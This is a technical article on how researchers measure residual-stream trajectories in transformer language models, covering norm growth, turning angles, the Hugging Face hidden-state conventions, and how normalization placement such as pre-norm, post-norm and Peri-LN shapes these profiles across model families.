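# Which Regularities in Residual-Stream Trajectories Replicate Across Model Families, Sizes and Training

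## How a token's path through a transformer is measured

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For every token position, the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which each layer changes in turn. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers who recorded these vectors layer by layer have reported that the vectors move in similar ways in quite different models. How far studies find that this similarity extends across model families, sizes and stages of training depends in part on how they measure the motion.

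Four patterns come up repeatedly:

- The length of the vector grows with depth.
- The first and last layers move the vector far.
- The middle layers move it little.
- Trajectories contract near the end, meaning roughly that separate paths draw together or that small disturbances shrink.

### The residual stream

Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains two sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Early transformers normalized the vector after each sublayer, whereas modern ones consistently normalize before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. In this "pre-norm" design a sublayer receives a normalized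 copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized original. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer l as four lines:

```
a_l     = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))
ĥ_l     = h_l + a_l
m_l     = MLP_l(Norm(ĥ_l))
h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l
```

Here h_l is the residual stream entering the layer, a_l is the attention output and m_l is the MLP output. Norm is usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. After the last block, a final norm prepares the vector for scoring.

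The trajectory of a token is the sequence h_0, h_1, ..., h_L, where h_0 is the embedding and L is the number of layers. A 12-layer model yields 13 points. GPT-2 and OPT add a position vector to the token's embedding before the first block, so the same word starts from a different h_0 at each position. Pythia adds no position vector, so every occurrence of a word starts from the same h_0.

The overall scale of the residual stream is arbitrary in a pre-norm model because every sublayer takes a normalized input. If the embedding and every sublayer output were multiplied by ten, each normalization layer would cancel the factor. The sublayers would receive the same inputs and the predictions would stay the same, apart from a negligible effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero. A norm of 200 in one family and 20 in another therefore means little by itself, so comparisons between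 families need ratios or angles.

Most of the evidence comes from seven families of models.

| Family and release | Developer | Parameters | Layers | Main release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124M–1.5B | 12–48 | Final weights |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70M–12B | 6–36 | Final weights and 154 checkpoints per model |
| OPT | Meta | 125M–175B | 12–96 | Final weights |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8B–405B | 32–126 | Final weights |
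| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B–72B | 24–80 | Final weights |
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 1B–32B | 16–64 | Final weights and training checkpoints |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B–27B | 26–46 | Final weights |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training. The pre-norm equations describe most of these models, but OPT-350m normalizes after each sublayer, and OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 normalize the sublayers' outputs. All seven families are open-weight, which the research requires. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record every intermediate vector. A model available only through an online interface returns text and at most some token probabilities, so outside researchers cannot check whether its trajectories follow the same patterns.

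### Six quantities and how they relate

The change that a layer makes is its step, Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l. In the definitions below, vertical bars denote ordinary Euclidean length.

- The norm is |h_l|, the length of the residual stream.
- The growth factor is |h_(l+1)| / |h_l|. Growth is exponential when this ratio is constant and above 1.
- The speed is |Δ_l|, the length of the step.
- The relative step is |Δ_l| / |h_l|, the length of the step divided by the norm of the vector it is added to.
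- The turning angle is arccos( h_l · h_(l+1) / (|h_l| |h_(l+1)|) ), the angle between the vectors before and after the layer. It ignores changes of norm.
- The step-to-step angle is arccos( Δ_l · Δ_(l+1) / (|Δ_l| |Δ_(l+1)|) ), the angle between two consecutive steps.

"Movement" can refer to several of these measures, and a layer that moves the vector more by one measure can move it less by another. If an early layer adds a step of length 5 to a vector of norm 10, and a late layer adds a step of length 20 to a vector of norm 100, both at right angles to the vector, the late step is four times as long but turns the vector by only about 11°, compared with 27° for the early step.

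| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 20 |
| Relative step | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Turning angle | 27° | 11° |
| Growth factor | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Speed has quadrupled while the turning angle has fallen by more than half. Whether late layers in this model move the vector more or less therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

The right angle in this example matters as well. Let r be the relative step and φ the angle between the step and the vector it is added to. Then

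```
growth factor      = √(1 + 2r cos φ + r²)
tan(turning angle) = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)
```

With r fixed at 0.5, a step along the vector (φ = 0°) multiplies the vector's norm by 1.5 without turning it. At 60°, the vector turns by 19° and its norm grows by a factor of 1.32. At 120°, the step partly cancels the vector, which turns by 30° while its norm shrinks by a factor of 0.87. In real models, φ varies with depth. Csordás and colleagues found that cos φ in Llama 3.1 70B is close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and positive in the second half. Relative step and turning angle can therefore vary differently with depth, even within a single model.

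The formulas also limit how far one step can turn the vector. If the relative step r is below 1, the turn is at most arcsin r, which is 30° for r = 0.5. A 90° turn requires a step longer than the vector it is added to. These limits help check reports of very large turns at the beginning and end of the network, such as those in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026).

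The step-to-step angle, which many papers call curvature, needs a reference value. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are within a degree or two of 90° from each other most of the time, so unrelated steps would produce an angle near 90°. A smooth path with many small steps would give angles near zero. Measured angles can fall in between, and Liu and colleagues caution that a large angle does not show whether the motion is smooth without a calibrated comparison. They then trained small residual networks on data from a process they controlled, partly to obtain such a comparison.

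Names and formulas vary between papers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) call speed "velocity" and define acceleration as the difference between successive speeds, so a path that turns a right angle between two steps of equal length has zero acceleration. Their "directional curvature" is the cosine of the angle between successive steps. It equals 1 when the path is straight, although their text describes higher curvature as more abrupt change. A second measure, "kinematic curvature", divides the length of the vector acceleration by the square of the speed. Doubling the length of every vector in a model would halve kinematic curvature and double the arc length, which is the sum of all the speeds along the path. Neither kinematic curvature nor arc length is suitable for comparing families unless the author first corrects for the scale of the stream.

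### Which tokens, and how to average them

A prompt gives one trajectory per token, and researchers have to reduce thousands or millions of these to one curve. Some keep only the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the next word. This suits questions about a particular answer, but it samples whatever token ends the prompt, often a punctuation mark. Others average over all tokens, so common words dominate the result. A third option is to average the occurrences of each vocabulary item and then average the items, which gives a rare word the same weight as "the". If common and rare words have different trajectories, the three methods will produce different curves from the same data.

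Measured speed also depends on whether tokens are averaged before or after it is calculated. Suppose that a layer moves one token five units in some direction and another token five units the opposite way. Their average speed is five units, but the average of their vectors does not move. In general, the speed of an averaged vector can never exceed the average speed of the individual vectors, so a trajectory of averaged vectors can understate how much individual tokens move. When Damirchi and colleagues used trajectory measures to separate correct from incorrect answers, they tried averaged activations, the last token alone and the continuation tokens alone, and all three did worse than their main procedure, which kept all tokens. The choice therefore affected classification, but the experiment does not show which average best describes a typical path.

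An average of ratios can also differ greatly from the ratio of the averages. If two tokens each take a step of 5, and one has norm 10 and the other norm 1,000, their relative steps average about 0.25, but the average step divided by the average norm is about 0.01. Such extreme pairs occur because the first token of a text often has a massive activation, which is a single coordinate with a very large value.

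Outlier tokens distort average angles less than average norms, since an angle cannot exceed 180°. In Pythia-410m, Liu and colleagues found a cluster of 0.4% of tokens whose direction stops changing early, and the ones they inspected were the first tokens of documents. Typical tokens turned about 0.45 radians (26°) per middle layer, so including 0.4% that do not turn lowers the average by about 0.1°. If the same share of tokens had norms a thousand times the usual size, the mean norm would rise fivefold. A median norm is therefore safer than a mean, which is hard to interpret unless the report states whether it includes the first token.

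Studies differ widely in the texts they use, the tokens they include and how they summarize the measurements. Liu and colleagues ran 4,800 web documents, cut to at most 1,024 tokens each, and averaged over about two million tokens, including the first tokens of each document. Csordás and colleagues used 10 grade-school mathematics problems for most of their results. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, took 96 long documents and dropped the first few tokens of each, along with any others whose norm far exceeded the document's median. They then summarized whole documents instead of single tokens. When two such studies report different results for a model, these choices may be the reason.

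### Layers, sublayers and the depth axis

A study can record the residual stream once per layer or after each sublayer. Recording after each sublayer can reveal motion that per-layer recording misses. For example, if attention adds 5 units in some direction and the MLP then subtracts 4, the stream has travelled 9 units, but the layer's net step is 1. Csordás and colleagues report both versions, and for the MLP they divide by the norm of the stream after attention has written to it, |h_l + a_l|. Pythia's blocks have no such intermediate state, because they compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same h_l and add both results at once. Any order an analyst imposes on the two is artificial, so whole layers are the safer unit for comparisons that include Pythia.

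Comparing models of different depth also requires a common horizontal axis. Absolute depth counts layers from the start or from the end. Relative depth divides the layer's index by the number of layers, as Liu and colleagues do. Song and colleagues use (t − 1)/(L − 2) for block t and leave out the embedding and the last block because they consider these closely tied to the vocabulary. In a 24-layer model, both conventions place the twelfth block at 0.5, but relative depth 1 is block 24 for Liu and colleagues and block 23 for Song and colleagues. A jump confined to the last layer therefore appears in a plot that uses the first convention but not in one that uses the second.

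Some patterns line up across models by layer number and others by relative depth. One layer takes up 8% of the relative axis in a 12-layer model and just over 1% in an 80-layer model, so an effect confined to the last layer will seem to shrink in deeper models when plotted by relative depth. An effect that always occupies the last tenth of the network will seem to spread when plotted by layer number. Liu and colleagues found that the large turns at the ends of Pythia models stay in the first and last layers whatever the depth. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. It seems sensible to align the ends by counting layers and the middle by relative depth.

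### The last saved state

Hugging Face's transformers library, which Liu and colleagues used, returns a list of "hidden states" with one entry for the embedding and one for each layer. In some models, the last entry is the output of the last block, h_L, after the final norm. Researchers can easily mistake it for h_L itself because the library applies the norm automatically.

In *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a GPT-2 user asked whether the last saved hidden state in version 3.1.0 was the raw h_L or the normed version. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the program saves the stream before each block, runs the last block, and applies the final norm before saving the last entry, so the raw h_L is not in the list. A copy of the library's code for OPT, Hugging Face's *opt-1b3 / modeling_opt.py*, follows the same order. OPT-350m has no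 final norm, but the code projects its last vector down to a smaller width before saving it, so the angle between that vector and the previous state is undefined.

For Llama and for GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind Pythia, whether the last saved state is normalized may depend on the version of the Hugging Face library. Newer versions collect the states with hooks, small routines that copy each block's output as the model runs. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes this mechanism, using the Llama code as an example. The hooks alone would capture the unnormalized vector, since the final norm comes after the last block, but the description doesn't specify whether the library then replaces the last entry with the normalized one. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that the last saved state and last_hidden_state do not always match. In GPT-NeoX, last_hidden_state is the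 output of the final norm, so if the last saved state equals it, that state is normalized.

Other tools follow other conventions, so the same model can have three different endpoints. vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, returns last-layer states without the output norm, according to its documentation page *Hidden State Extraction*. The essay *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the "logit lens" (a way of reading next-token guesses from intermediate layers), uses block outputs after normalization but before the learned gain.

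The resulting error can be large. Without its gain, LayerNorm or RMSNorm rescales the vector to length √d, where d is the width of the stream. For a width of 4,096, that length is 64. If the stream had reached a norm of 400 and the last block changed nothing, the saved states would still show a step of length 336 and a growth factor of 0.16. RMSNorm without a gain preserves the vector's direction, but the learned gain can turn the vector sharply when one coordinate dominates. In two dimensions, for example, a gain that multiplies the first coordinate of (100, 10) by 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged produces (5, 10), a turn of 58°. LayerNorm can also turn the vector by subtracting the mean.

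The final norm may account for part of the reported last-layer jump, but probably not all of it. Liu and colleagues computed their angles from the library's saved states and found a large turn at the last layer in Pythia and Qwen. They found no such turn in OPT, even though its code saves the normalized vector, so the final norm does not produce a large turn in every family. Csordás and colleagues calculated relative steps from the sublayer outputs, which the final norm does not affect, and still saw an increase over the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B. The final norm cannot explain this increase, which begins several layers before the norm is applied. For any particular model, recording the last block's output directly and repeating the measurement would show how much of the jump comes from the norm.

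### What counts as replication

A pattern can replicate across models in some respects but not others. Models agree in direction, the weakest form of agreement, if, for example, the norm is larger at the end than at the beginning in every model tested. They agree in shape if, for instance, the norm rises by a constant factor per layer in all of them, or rises slowly at first and then steeply from the same relative depth. They agree in number if a value, such as a growth factor of 1.05, is the same in all of them within a stated margin.

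Growth rates depend on whether depth is measured in layers or as a fraction of the whole network. A growth factor of 1.05 per layer multiplies the residual-stream norm by 3.2 over 24 layers and by about 50 over 80 layers. If the norm grows exponentially in two models of different depth, they can have the same growth per layer or the same total growth, but not both. Anyone claiming that the growth rate replicates therefore needs to specify whether it is the rate per layer or over the full depth.

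Model families differ in architecture, training data, vocabulary and training recipe all at once, so agreement between them is strong evidence that a pattern is general, but disagreement is hard to trace to a cause. Several models from one family are weaker evidence than the same number from different families, because they share most of these features. Differences between sizes within a family are easier to interpret. *Pythia* describes a suite of 16 models all trained on public data in exactly the same order, so data order cannot explain differences between them. However, larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so comparing sizes alone cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

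Comparisons over training use checkpoints, and they benefit from an untrained baseline because the architecture alone may produce some regularities. Song and colleagues created one by replacing the weights inside the blocks with random numbers, then compared 156 such runs with 8 trained models from five families. The remaining comparison is across random seeds, where a developer retrains the same model from different random starting weights, and sometimes with the data in a different order. The spread between these reruns shows how much two models can differ by chance, so a difference between families that is smaller than this spread needs no further explanation.

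## What the design of the transformer block predicts, and experiments that change it

Some of the patterns follow from adding vectors, even in an untrained model. A pre-norm block adds each sublayer's output to the stream, and the normalization before each sublayer keeps these outputs at a similar size from layer to layer. This is enough to make the stream's norm grow and its direction turn sharply at first, then less in later layers. If random weights already produce a pattern, finding it in seven model families is little evidence about what the models learned.

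### The square-root baseline

The squared length of the stream after a layer is

```
|h_l + Δ_l|² = |h_l|² + 2 h_l·Δ_l + |Δ_l|²
```

The middle term is positive when the step points along the stream and negative when it points against it. Random weights favor neither, and unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, so in an untrained model the term is close to zero. As Csordás and colleagues point out, sublayer outputs also have the same expected norm at initialization, because every sublayer reads a normalized vector. If every layer takes a step of length s at a right angle to the stream, then

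```
|h_l|         = √(|h_0|² + l·s²)
turning angle = arctan(s / |h_l|)
```

The norm grows like the square root of depth, and each step turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. With s = 1, two different starting norms give these values:

| Layer | Norm before the layer, starting from 1 | Turn | Norm before the layer, starting from 0.1 | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 0.10 | 84° |
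| 2 | 1.41 | 35° | 1.00 | 45° |
| 3 | 1.73 | 30° | 1.42 | 35° |
| 4 | 2.00 | 27° | 1.73 | 30° |
| 24 | 4.90 | 12° | 4.80 | 12° |

A large first turn followed by smaller ones can therefore appear without training. The size of the first turn depends only on the length of the embedding relative to the first step. A model family with short embeddings would show a very large turn in its first layer and then behave much like a family with long embeddings.

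*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) contains the same calculation for independent layer outputs of length 1, whose sum has an expected squared norm of L after L layers. That agrees with measurements by Kim, Lee and colleagues in *Peri-LN* (2025), who found that the variance of the stream in untrained pre-norm models rises roughly linearly with depth. Variance here is taken across a vector's coordinates. When their mean is near zero, it is about the squared norm divided by the width, so the norm grows roughly as the square root of depth.

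Real untrained models depart from the baseline in two ways. First, attention steps tend to be shorter than MLP steps, because attention averages over earlier tokens and the average of unrelated vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves. In one design that *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) analyzes, the variance of the attention output is between 0 and 0.5, and the variance of the MLP output is 1. Second, the same paper reports some correlation between a block's output and the stream, which its derivation leaves out. The correlation could in theory make the variance grow faster, but the growth observed in practice was modest.

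With a starting norm of 1, the baseline predicts a growth factor that falls from 1.41 in the first layer to 1.02 in the twenty-fourth, so the growth is not exponential. It also predicts that the turn is smallest in the last layer, rather than a jump there.

The design does not predict late contraction either. A layer passes a small disturbance on unchanged and adds the sublayers' response to it. Normalization divides by the length of the stream, so this response weakens as the stream grows. When |h_l|² is proportional to l, each layer multiplies the squared size of the disturbance by about 1 + c/l for some constant c, and L layers multiply it by roughly L^c. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) derives power-law growth of this kind for untrained pre-norm transformers and confirms the theory in deep vision transformers, where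 attention runs in both directions. Disturbances therefore grow fast at first and more slowly afterwards. The stream lengthens as well, so the angle between two neighboring trajectories may widen or narrow, depending on c, but the change is gradual and does not begin at a particular late layer.

### What exponential growth requires

For the growth factor to stay constant, steps must lengthen in proportion to the stream. How long they have to be depends on their direction. Take a growth factor of 1.045 per layer, about the rate in GPT-2 XL:

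| Cosine between step and stream | Relative step needed | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.30 | 17° |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 12° |
| 1 (fully aligned) | 0.045 | 0° |

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84°, which is close to a right angle, but it reduces the step needed for the same norm growth by more than a quarter. It is about six times the typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is 0.016. Two models can therefore have identical norm curves even if one turns its vectors by 17° per layer and the other doesn't turn them at all.

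Total growth across a network is a poor test of whether the norm grows exponentially. At a factor of 1.045 per layer, the norm rises 2.9-fold over 24 layers, while the square-root baseline starting from 1 rises fivefold, and the exponential curve overtakes it only at about 43 layers. The growth factor at each layer is a better test, because it stays constant under exponential growth and falls steadily under the baseline. For the same reason, a larger final norm in deeper models is weak evidence of exponential growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that last-layer variance was higher in deeper models, comparing pre-norm models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers, but the baseline also predicts an increase, by a factor of about 2.5 over that range.

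*Learning in Compact Spaces* argues that a layer can overwrite what is in the stream only if its output is about as long as the stream. Training may therefore lengthen the later steps as the stream grows. If every layer wrote a step as long as the stream and at a right angle to it, the norm would grow by a factor of 1.41 per layer. The norm thus grows exponentially when all layers keep the same relative influence, and with the square root of depth when they all keep the same absolute step length.

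Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, works against such growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* identifies the normalization gains at the blocks' inputs as the likely source of the late blocks' larger outputs, because regularization limits the weights themselves.

Theoretical results on growth are mostly upper bounds, which limit how fast the norm can grow but don't show that it grows that fast. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives*, bound the length of a residual update by c|h|^q + b, where q controls how quickly updates can grow with the stream. With q = 1, the stream can grow exponentially. Pre-norm blocks have q = 0 because normalizing a sublayer's input limits the size of its output, so the norm can grow at most linearly with depth. This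 bound uses the same limit for every layer, but training can give later layers larger outputs than earlier ones, and the norm may then follow an exponential curve over the 12 to 126 layers of a real network. Exponential growth in a pre-norm model is therefore a property of its trained weights.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute exponentially growing variance to the pre-norm design itself, but their lemma only places the variance between linear and exponential growth in depth. Their recursion multiplies the variance σ² by (1 + 1/σ) at each layer, up to constants. If the constants are 1, each layer adds σ to σ², so the variance grows like the square of depth and the norm grows in proportion to depth. That is faster than the baseline but much slower than exponential, so the case for exponential growth has to rest on measurements.

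### Design differences between the families

The seven families share the residual stream but differ in several choices that could alter the profile.

| Design choice | How the families differ | Expected effect on the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Order of sublayers | Pythia computes attention and MLP in parallel; the others compute them in sequence | In parallel blocks, the MLP cannot respond to the same layer's attention output |
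| Input and output embeddings | GPT-2, OPT, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 up to 3B use one matrix for both; Pythia, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and larger Qwen2.5 models use two | With one matrix, the starting vector lies in the same space as the output directions, which may change how far it has to turn |
| Embedding scale | Gemma 2 multiplies embeddings by the square root of the width | A longer starting vector and a smaller first turn |
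| Initial output weights | GPT-2 and OPT shrink them according to depth; OLMo 2 does not | Shorter steps at the start of training |
| Weight decay | Strength varies by recipe, and OLMo 2 exempts the embeddings | Stronger decay discourages long late steps; exempting embeddings keeps the starting vector longer |
| Output normalization | OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 normalize sublayer outputs; OPT-350m normalizes after the addition | Learned gains set the step length, or the norm resets after each sublayer |

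Initial scaling alone can change the early profile considerably. If a 24-layer model divides each layer's step by √24, a stream with a starting norm of 1 ends at 1.41 instead of 5. The turns then fall only from 12° at the first layer to 8° at the last, so the first turn barely stands out. With a starting norm of 0.1, the first turn is 64° and is prominent again. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) reports experiments in which this kind of scaling stabilized the norm even in very deep networks.

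The choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm probably matters less. Only LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1, ..., 1). Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. On average, the vectors in both groups had almost no component in that direction, so LayerNorm had little to remove.

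Because released families change many of these choices at once, only experiments that alter a single choice can isolate its effect.

### Removing normalization

Gu and colleagues used the nanoGPT code to train three versions of a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, with five random seeds per version. One was an ordinary pre-norm model, one had no normalization, and one normalized only the vectors from which attention computes its queries and keys, which determine which tokens attend to which. Each run was planned to last 20,000 iterations, or about 9.8 billion tokens. All five runs without normalization diverged by iteration 7,500, and the other ten finished. Validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out text, was 3.03–3.06 for the pre-norm models and 3.21–3.23 for the models that normalized only the inputs to queries and keys.

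For one seed without normalization, the authors measured the typical token norm entering each block at iteration 6,750, shortly before the model failed:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 40.4 |

In this profile, the norm stays almost flat for six blocks, rises more than tenfold across two, and drops before the last. The ninth block multiplies the norm by 4.1, which requires a step at least 3.1 times as long as the vector it changes. Without normalization, the norm still ends larger than it starts, but the profile has a different shape, neither a square root nor an exponential. This evidence comes from a single failing model, so it does not show what the profile would be in a healthy model without normalization.

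Norm growth did not cause the failure, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the way unnormalized attention amplifies gradients. When they resumed the run from iteration 6,750, the largest attention score before the softmax rose from 40,000 to 6.2 billion by iteration 6,781, when the first invalid number appeared. The stream remained far below the largest number the hardware format can represent. Their explanation is consistent with the success of the version that normalizes only queries and keys.

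A trained model can learn to work without normalization. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. The model broke irreparably when this was done in every layer at once, but reached a loss of 3.000 when it was done one layer at a time with about 500 million tokens of further training. A control model that kept LayerNorm and received the same fine-tuning had a loss of 2.966.

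Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the models without LayerNorm had higher loss than the best models with it. The difference was 0.086 for small, 0.096 for medium, 0.081 for large and 0.025 for XL. On the full Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but very high losses on a few texts raised its mean to 130.

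These results separate growth over depth from variation between tokens. The fixed averages differ from layer to layer, so each sublayer still divides by a number suited to its depth, but the models no longer correct for each token's scale. They can work without that correction because, as Heimersheim notes, the scale of GPT-2's stream varies little between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers. The models of Baroni and colleagues are less suitable for studying that variation, since their fine-tuning penalized differences in scale between tokens. Both sets of weights are public, so researchers could measure whether the original norm curve persists after the removal.

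### Moving and scaling normalization

Post-norm blocks normalize after the addition, which resets the norm at every sublayer. The stream therefore cannot accumulate length, so later steps do not lose influence because of such growth. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models that differed only in where they normalized. In the pre-norm model, the angle between the vectors at different layers shrank with depth, and removing almost any single layer after the first barely affected performance. In the post-norm model, the early layers were more similar to one another, while the deeper layers were more distinct and more important. This reversal is strong evidence that the placement of normalization affects where in the network the vector turns, at least in small models.

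Sun and colleagues also proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps the pre-norm design but divides the output of each normalization layer by √l, where l is the layer's number. In a 12-layer model of the same size trained for 10,000 steps, the layer variances reached roughly 175 under ordinary pre-norm and 25 with the scaling, a norm about 2.6 times smaller. With scaled initialization, which shrinks the output weights at the start of training, variances still reached nearly 200. Training can evidently undo a change to the starting weights, while the divisor is a fixed part of the network.

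The paper's explanation is that the scaling lets deep layers contribute more, but at initialization it should make them contribute less. If a sublayer's output is proportional to its input, the scaling shortens step l to 1/√l. The squared steps then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., and the norm after 24 layers is 2.2 instead of 5. But the last step is so short that it turns the vector by only 5°, compared with 12° in the baseline. Any gain in the influence of late layers must therefore come from training.

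The evidence that it does is mixed. Sun and colleagues report lower training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters and more varied representations in deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same method at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found no discernible improvement in three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. The scaling instead concentrated computation in earlier layers, as the initial step sizes would suggest. Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues found that their method works less well when combined with scaled initialization. The scaling does clearly reduce norm growth.

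*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a design that separates the length of the stream from its direction. Layers read only the direction, and the length passes through the network as a separate multiplier. Each layer can then apply its own gain, and these gains would compound into exponential growth. To limit this, the design removes the part of each layer's output that points along the stream. This eliminates the middle term of the squared-length formula, but the remaining orthogonal update still adds its own squared length, so the design also includes learned controls on the update's size.

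### Normalizing the outputs of sublayers

Kim and colleagues use the name Peri-LN for blocks that normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer. If the output has roughly constant variance β, each sublayer adds about β to the stream's variance, so the variance grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. To test this, they trained post-norm, pre-norm and Peri-LN models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with five seeds per configuration.

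In the post-norm models, variance stayed roughly constant over depth. In the pre-norm models, its growth with depth was near-linear at first and became exponential during training. In the Peri-LN models, it grew moderately with depth throughout training. These differences held at all three sizes, which makes this comparison the clearest controlled evidence that normalization placement determines the shape of the norm curve.

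| Size | Pre-norm loss | Peri-LN loss | Pre-norm runs that diverged | Peri-LN runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 3.43 | 3.34 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5B | 3.29 | 3.18 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2B | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Each output normalization layer has a learned gain, so sublayers can still take steps of different lengths. If every gain were fixed at 1, all the steps would have the same length. The starting vector would have that length too, because a Peri-LN model also normalizes its embedding. If the steps also stayed orthogonal to the stream, the first four sublayers would turn it by 45°, 35°, 30° and 27°, as in the square-root baseline, however long the model trained.

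Kim and colleagues trained versions with fixed gains, though without the embedding normalization, and report that contributions to the stream weakened in the deeper layers. When the gains could change, they started near 1 and diverged with depth, and the loss was slightly lower. Training thus adjusts step lengths somewhat even where the design limits growth. The initial gain also affects growth. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a large model whose output gains start out inversely proportional to the number of layers. With 24 orthogonal steps of length 1/24, a stream that starts at length 1 would grow by only 2%.

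Gemma 2 normalizes both the inputs and the outputs of its sublayers, as Peri-LN does. OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs, along with the queries and keys inside attention, but not the MLP's input. Kim and colleagues also trained models of the OLMo 2 type and found similar loss and stability. The difference affects how to interpret the norm in trajectory measurements. The overall scale of the stream is arbitrary in Gemma 2, as in a pre-norm model, but it matters in OLMo 2 because the MLP would respond differently to a longer vector.

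Output normalization may also limit the extreme norms at the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports each model's largest ratio of first-token norm to typical norm, which ranges from 10 to 42 across five Pythia models but only from 1.5 to 2.7 across three OLMo 2 models. The two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot identify the cause. However, removing output normalization in a separate, simplified setting created a spike at the first token, which supports the explanation. Given these ratios, an average norm that includes first tokens could be badly distorted in Pythia and almost unaffected in OLMo 2.

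Slower norm growth does not guarantee a better model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 512 layers. Models with Peri-LN and with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Post-norm models diverged from 192 layers onward. Adjusting the learning rate separately for each method did not remove these failures. The models in the seven families have at most 126 layers, and most have far fewer, so the results do not show that output normalization harms them. The results are evidence against treating norm growth as a defect that designers should always suppress.

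### Hyper-connections

All the designs so far keep one vector per token. Hyper-connections replace it with n parallel streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, write the update as

```
X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X_l)
```

X_l is a table with one row per stream. The block F reads from the streams with weights H_pre and writes back to them with weights H_post, while H_res holds the weights for mixing the streams. All three depend on the token. With a single stream, the equation reduces to the ordinary residual update.

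There is then no single norm to compare. Suppose that a model starts with four identical copies of a vector of length 10, and that further on the streams are orthogonal, with lengths 40, 5, 5 and 5. Several measurements are reasonable, and they disagree:

| Measurement | Start | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stream | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Any other stream | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All streams joined into one long vector | 20 | 40.9 | 2.0 |
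| Sum of the streams | 40 | 40.9 | 1.02 |

The same data can show fourfold growth, shrinkage or hardly any change, depending on how growth is measured. Steps are ambiguous too, because mixing can change the streams even when the block writes nothing. Some versions require every row and column of H_res to contain non-negative weights that sum to 1, so mixing can shorten the joined vector but cannot lengthen it. Researchers also cannot match streams between models by number, because relabeling the streams along with their weights leaves the computation unchanged.

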